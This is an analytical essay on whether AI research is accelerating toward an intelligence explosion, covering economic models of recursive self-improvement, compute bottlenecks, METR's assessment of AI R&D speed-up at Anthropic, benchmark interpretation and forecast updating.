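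The returns to capability and efficiency both have to exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, developers spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. It happened in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. An efficiency return of 1.07 is the slow case in the table above, so many of the explosions may not be very fast. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, which is a reason to think 49% is too high.

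In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more productive each improvement in AI must make research for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score combining many benchmarks. They take the return to research to be about 1, because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort to sustain the loop. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

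For comparison, staff at Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and

$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09$$

so each point was worth about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the true return lower still. But 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. An average can stay below the threshold for some time after the latest models have passed it. In the METR note, two of the paper's authors say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

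### What slows the loop down

Computing power for experiments is the obstacle AI researchers mention most. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so a lot of extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, remove bugs before running them and stop them once the result was clear.

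Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data to test this and got two opposite answers. In their main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements, so extra thinking achieves little without extra chips. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models.

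Some improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If the two are equal, making the algorithms ten times better doesn't increase ability until training compute grows too. Past software progress would then be a poor guide to progress with a fixed number of chips, because researchers made it while their computing power was growing quickly.

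Training takes time as well, often months for a leading model. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But if every run takes two months, growth can't reach infinity by a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that reaching it would require the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is harder to achieve than economic models suggest.

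That is less reassuring than it sounds, because growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes two months, the first doubles ability, the second quadruples it, and the multiplier keeps doubling with each generation. After six generations, which take one year, ability has grown by a factor of about two million.

The difficulty of finding new ideas is already part of r, but it can also rise unevenly. Researchers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Suppose two stages of training each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage becomes free, the total cost only halves. Progress could therefore speed up, which would look like the start of an explosion, and then stall on the part that AI can't improve.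 Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" for this reason.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

A large speed-up of researchers speeds up AI progress much less. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up the company's researchers to cause that.

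Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better software, and AI researchers speed up only the software. If software used to supply a share s of progress, doubling the total requires software to improve

$$1+\frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. That is three times if software supplied half of the progress, and two and a half times if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

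Researchers also need experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of each. Under this assumption, a developer needs four times as much labour to double output through labour alone, and nine times as much to triple it. To double overall progress, researchers must therefore work roughly four to nine times faster.

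That is the speed-up needed at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold, though she stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate but weak evidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity.

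Tenfold here means everybody thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in his debate with Hanson.

The same assumptions also imply that speeding up researchers a hundredfold would make software improve only ten times as fast. If software had supplied half of earlier progress, AI overall would improve only five and a half times as fast, though that would still be extraordinary.

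The square root is the weakest step because it puts Cotra between Whitfill and Wu's two answers, and the data don't favour that position over either answer. If thinking were useless without more experiments, speeding up researchers could not have doubled the pace. A confirmed doubling caused by AI would therefore count against the strictest version of the computing bottleneck.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

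The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and that the AIs' work will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

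Patel's main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

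He then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a theorem mostly for the understanding it brings, so grinding through a list of conjectures leaves out much of what they want. AI developers mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models better, and they can find out by trying it. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would then be enough for a lot of progress. Patel's example is the transformer. Several of its ingredients were in use before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

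*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers some of the objections readers raised. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve without cheating, and that Patel had skipped this step. He replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also pointed out that methods developed for one kind of task often work for others, as the transformer and reasoning models did.

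This reply is only partly convincing. As Branwen objected, we can't tell from prediction scores when a model becomes useful. The gains from reasoning models also suggest that improvements on checkable tasks spread unevenly to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up progress on benchmarks and algorithms while remaining weaker at major breakthroughs and at the judgement researchers call taste.

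Wu also worried about data, which automated researchers can't simply think up. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. This is ordinary work for AI researchers and requires no special knowledge of the subjects in the text, so AI could plausibly take it over. But Cunningham and colleagues think filtering is probably a one-off gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing.

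### Naam's doubts

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology but doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive gains in AI capabilities lead to much smaller gains in research. He also argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

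The last point is the most important, and Cotra's calculation includes it too. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, AI could make every researcher ten times as fast and progress might still only hold steady. A large productivity gain at a laboratory therefore does not prove an explosion. The two analyses differ over whether AI's help is growing fast enough to more than offset the extra difficulty.

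Naam's estimate of the shortfall is much less certain. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop has to become about 1.7 times as strong. Estimates within this one framework differ by a factor of three or more, mainly showing how little anyone has measured. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's finding at Anthropic has since weakened that claim. He had acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

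Neither Patel nor Naam has a direct measurement of how much each new model speeds up research compared with the one before, which would settle the question. Patel better explains why AI might be good at AI research, while Naam better explains why that might not be enough.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and expects AI to look godlike by 2040 with or without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubts that safety discussions should centre on this question. But the difference between a year and a decade matters a great deal for judging whether AGI will arrive suddenly.

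### A fast change that starts from AI able to do research

If recursive self-improvement works, it would accelerate AI progress rapidly and continuously, but it would start from AI that can already do much of AI research, not from narrow AI. A system that can choose experiments, write the code, interpret the results and plan the next step already has many of the abilities that people mean by general intelligence. Recursive self-improvement could explain how such a system becomes vastly better, but not how it first arose.

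Patel's version comes closest to closing this gap. He calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research, but still poor at much else, to produce generally capable AI within about a year. But GPT-6 is not narrow in the way that AlphaGo was, and people have spent years watching its predecessors become more general. Patel's forecast also shows that someone can anticipate this transition.

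He expects that year to bring as much progress as the six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Monthly tests would show about half a year's progress each month on average, probably less at first and more towards the end. That would leave people very little time to react, but it would not be a single step.

Research might speed up most abruptly just before full automation. If AI does 90% of research tasks, people can give each remaining task ten times as much attention. At 99%, they can give each one a hundred times as much. Where the human tasks are the bottleneck, going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit on the pace of research tenfold. That would take nine months if AI learned one percentage point of the tasks a month. This is a good reason to expect steady progress in automation to sharply accelerate research, and anyone who tracked the share of automated tasks could see the acceleration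 approaching.

Self-improvement gives more support to the idea that one developer could pull far ahead. Suppose two developers follow the r = 1.5 path, one three months behind the other. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, it is more than eight times as good, although the gap is still three months. Sharing or copying methods would shrink that lead, as Hanson argued, while secrecy would preserve it.

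Even if AI research sped itself up, the rest of the world might not change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI becomes much better at software, mathematics and other easily checked work, while messier parts of the economy change slowly. An AI that improved only its own training methods could do very well as measured by r and still be unable to run a hospital.

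## Reading current measurements for signs of a jump

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear in test scores before it reaches hospitals or national accounts. Several groups now publish such scores every few weeks. They are easy to misread, because a new record can look dramatic when it is only a few months ahead of the trend.

### Converting a record into months of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts AI models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

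$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174. The previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by 14 points a year, so the gap between the two records is worth

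$$\frac{174-169}{14}\approx0.36\text{ years}$$

or about four months of progress.

A discontinuity is measured by comparing a new record with the record expected from the trend by that date, since some improvement would have happened anyway. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June with 162.5, and five more months at the usual rate would have taken it to about 168. Fable 5.2 scored nearly six points more than that, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. AI Impacts counted a jump only if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the usual rate, which would be 140 points here. Fable 5.2 is only 120 points above a small, weak model from April 2023 that scored 54.

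Even the five months are uncertain, because the 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166 and Epoch AI's scores shift a little as it revises the index. Nobody knows whether a one-point gain at 170 represents as much added ability as a one-point gain at 130.

The biggest break in the ECI's record came in September 2024 with the first reasoning models. Models that don't reason at length had been improving by about six points a year, which would have put the best of them at about 131 that month. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, more than ten months ahead of that trend. On a single mathematics exam, the larger o1 had seemed to jump ahead of the trend by about a decade. Such a jump looks smaller on a broad index because most of the index's tests measure other abilities, but the broad index is the better guide to general ability.

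Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has followed a straight line, a hyperbola or one of six other curves. The researchers fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not show whether the faster trend was speeding up.

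The fourth measure, from a test in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. Faster progress there may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Measuring ability in hours of work

METR measures something easier to picture. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". It grows roughly exponentially, so the conversion uses doublings:

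$$\text{months of progress}=D\,\log_2\frac{H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{old}}}$$

where H is the time horizon and D is the number of months it usually takes to double.

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 14 hours. Two months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking hacking abilities. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used its scores on other tests to estimate a time horizon of around 40 hours. The increase from 14 to 40 hours is about one and a half doublings. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate the increase represents about four and a half months of progress. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it represents more than ten months. Because the result depends on the assumed doubling time, the two should be reported together.

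The 50% standard also matters because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks with 50% reliability, but only one-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

The test also limited Todd's estimate, because METR's longest task took people 30 hours. A benchmark becomes saturated, and stops being informative, when the best models get nearly everything right. Under the ECI formula with a steepness of 0.15, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.9%, and one 40 points above it scores 99.8%. On a test of 100 questions, that difference is less than one question, yet ten ECI points represent more than eight months of progress. A saturated test can therefore hide a jump. It can also suggest one that never happened, because a single lucky answer changes the estimate a lot.

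METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had an extremely wide range, and small changes to the tests might have altered the result meaningfully, according to *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a February Sky News story carried by Coast FM. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

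### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones. On that index, Mythos Preview represented about six months' progress in two months. Anthropic's estimate of how much the trend had steepened depended heavily on which model it took as the start of the faster growth. Growth rose about 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the change began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and more than fourfold if it began with Opus 4.6. There are so few models after the change that one good result could produce either figure.

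Todd considered four explanations. The first was that the result was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The second was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring forward gains that it could not keep repeating. The third was that models had learned general skills for long tasks, and the fourth was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the old trend.

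The catching-up explanation is easy to check against other developers' scores. Outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161, which is probably a little too high. The public trend predicted nearly 160 for that date, so the model was about a month ahead of the industry. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released sixteen days later, scored 161.7. When a company that has been slightly behind catches up, its own scores jump even though the industry trend hardly changes.

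On this evidence, Mythos Preview was a larger model close to the industry's trend, not a jump. It may have been an early sign of faster progress at Anthropic, but one model was not enough evidence to establish that.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at whether AI is speeding up AI research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The team published the assessment on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

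METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

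When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.9 times the old rate, the past year brought about 23 months of progress, compared with about 17 months at 1.4 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the total is 1.9, AI alone would account for a pace of

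$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx1.7$$

times the old one. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other things besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

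Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to say so and to list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

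These arrangements are a reason to trust METR's honesty, but they still leave wide uncertainty. The redacted evidence could strengthen the case, as METR implies, but readers who haven't seen it have to rely on one team's interpretation of data that METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

Small differences in these measurements can matter a lot. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's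 early-warning threshold.

Another threshold, in Anthropic's safety policy, is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, while Cotra thinks it already has. Nothing changes abruptly at a factor of two, so the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters for the policy but has little bearing on whether there will be a jump. A developer that works at 1.9 times its old pace for a year gradually gets about eleven months ahead of its former trend.

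### Models that outsiders can't see

AI developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Suppose a developer improves its internal model by one point every month but releases it only twice a year. The public sees no change for six months, then a jump of six points. If the developer skips a release, the next jump is twelve points, even though its researchers still saw a gain of one point every month.

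METR dealt with this by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this choice affects how sudden the progress looks. One can argue from the public models alone that there was a single step at Mythos Preview and ordinary progress otherwise, but with the unreleased models included, the points look more like a rising curve. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

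This is evidence against reading Mythos Preview as a sudden event, but outsiders have limited ability to check it. A laboratory could also have a real jump without disclosing it, and the public charts would stay on trend. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try them.

### What researchers say about their own speed

METR had good reasons not to base its argument on what staff say. In its study of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Todd points out that they had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

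When METR (2026) tried to repeat the study with newer tools, the results suggested that AI now saved time. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some programmers also now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thought programmers were probably faster than a year earlier but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

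Surveys of a laboratory's own staff have further weaknesses. Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview was informal and voluntary, which favours responses from the people who use AI most. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, thought the true productivity gain was about 1.6-fold, not fourfold. In a May review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

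Self-reports may still be useful for showing change. Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of about twofold in February and a mean of fourfold in April, and by November informal reports had reached twelvefold. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the true gain has grown about sixfold since February. But the exaggeration may have grown too, because the researchers' jobs have changed. A researcher who now spends the day directing agents may be comparing it with work she would never have attempted by hand.

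### Google DeepMind's different answer

If today's best models are good enough to double the pace of research, other laboratories with similar models should see some effect. Google DeepMind addressed this in October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the new model of that name. According to the news site Decrypt, the report found that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal measure of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. It saw no significant speed-up from AI.

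In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The Arabic edition, by Morris (2026), is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: Our AI models develop themselves").

The two statements can both be true. As Naam has argued, AI may be doing much of the work needed just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains made after October. But the October statement deserves more weight until the company publishes measurements showing an acceleration, because it came with figures and an executive competing for customers has reason to describe his models as improving themselves.

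If general progress in AI doubled the pace at Anthropic, Google DeepMind's own records should show a similar acceleration within a few months, because its models are not far behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the ECI in October, three points behind the leaders, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. If Google DeepMind's records still show no acceleration by the middle of 2027, something particular to Anthropic is a better explanation, and a measurement error also becomes more likely.

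### How forecasts have moved

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. In November all the group's forecasters expected it during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

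They took METR's figures to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of their scenario. Their own model had badly underestimated this. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, it gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

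The agreement among these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and would all be wrong if those data were misleading. Filtering the model's runs is also a questionable fix. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model's structure may be wrong, and the runs that survive the filter all share that structure. The forecasters acknowledge this problem and tried to find out why the model had failed, but reached no firm conclusions.

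Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress too. He may still reject the single-event claim, since even his "slow" takeoff was very fast by ordinary standards.

Other forecasters expect much later dates. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answers, published in June, were many years after 2027.

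Part of the gap comes from timing, since the panel answered half a year before METR's assessment. The milestones also differ, but this explains less of the gap than it seems to, because the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, which is at least as demanding as beating the 90th percentile. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a faster pace at one laboratory, on tasks with clear answers, will carry over to the rest of professional work.

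### What each view predicts

To judge whether AGI will arrive suddenly, it helps to ask what people should observe if each view is right. Forecasts of its arrival date don't help much.

| What to watch | Single event | Continuous acceleration | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Stay near the old trend, then gain years of progress at once in many unrelated abilities | Rise by more each quarter than in the one before | Rise by about the same amount each year, with records a few months early or late |
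| Rival laboratories | One developer moves years ahead | Rivals stay a few months behind, though each month comes to represent more ability | Rivals stay a few months and a few points behind |
| The economy | Little unusual beforehand, then large changes within months or a few years | AI revenue and demand for chips grow at a rising rate before output does | AI grows at about its past rate, and overall growth changes slowly |
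| Unreleased models | Internal records, tested every few weeks, show the same leap | Internal records form a smooth, steepening curve even where public releases look like steps | Internal models stay ahead of public ones by a constant margin |

The row on unreleased models best distinguishes a jump from an acceleration, but it is also the one outsiders can rarely check. METR's work at Anthropic is the main exception, and its findings there fit the middle column.

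The public record on rival models fits a single event poorly. By 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, eight days after Fable's release. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity tests, the best models that anyone can download match the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

To suggest a jump, scores need to rise across unrelated abilities, because leaps in one ability are common. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet take over its work.

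An industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth has sped up. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total grows faster as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and then 6.7-fold.

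The price of computing power may be a better early sign. The cost of renting a given chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen 30% in four months. If AI workers become much more valuable, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run them. A single rise could also come from a temporary shortage, so the test is whether the price keeps rising as new chip plants and data centres open.

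### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far such observations should change someone's beliefs. A person multiplies the probability she gave each view beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that view is true, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose she starts with 10% on a single event, 40% on continuous acceleration and 50% on steady progress. She gives METR's finding a 50% chance under acceleration, which predicts something like it. She gives it 10% under steady progress, where it would be unlikely, though METR could be mistaken. She gives it 20% under a single event, since that view allows almost any pace beforehand. She then gives Google DeepMind's October report of no speed-up a 60% chance under a single event, 40% under acceleration and 80% under steady progress.

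| | Single event | Continuous acceleration | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of METR's finding | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Probability after METR | 7% | 74% | 19% |
| Chance of Google DeepMind's report | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Probability after both | 9% | 61% | 30% |

The evidence of 2026 shifts a lot of probability to acceleration, mostly from steady progress, and barely changes the probability of a single event. It hasn't refuted the single-event view, but fast progress doesn't support that view either.

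The result depends on how much she trusts METR's figure. If she prefers the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the finding separates the views less sharply. She might then give the finding a probability of 25% under a single event, 40% under acceleration and 20% under steady progress. After both pieces of evidence, her probabilities for the three views would be 9%, 40% and 50%, almost exactly where she began.

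She also has to avoid counting evidence twice. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment, so the new forecast mostly repeats that evidence and shouldn't count as a third observation. Google DeepMind's report is a better second observation because it comes from another company's records.

Other evidence could quickly change her mind about a single event. Suppose evaluators found that one laboratory's internal models had made five years' progress between one monthly test and the next, across many kinds of work. If she gives that result a 30% chance under a single event, 1% under acceleration and 0.1% under steady progress, seeing it would raise her probability of a single event from 9% to 81%, but only after the jump had happened.
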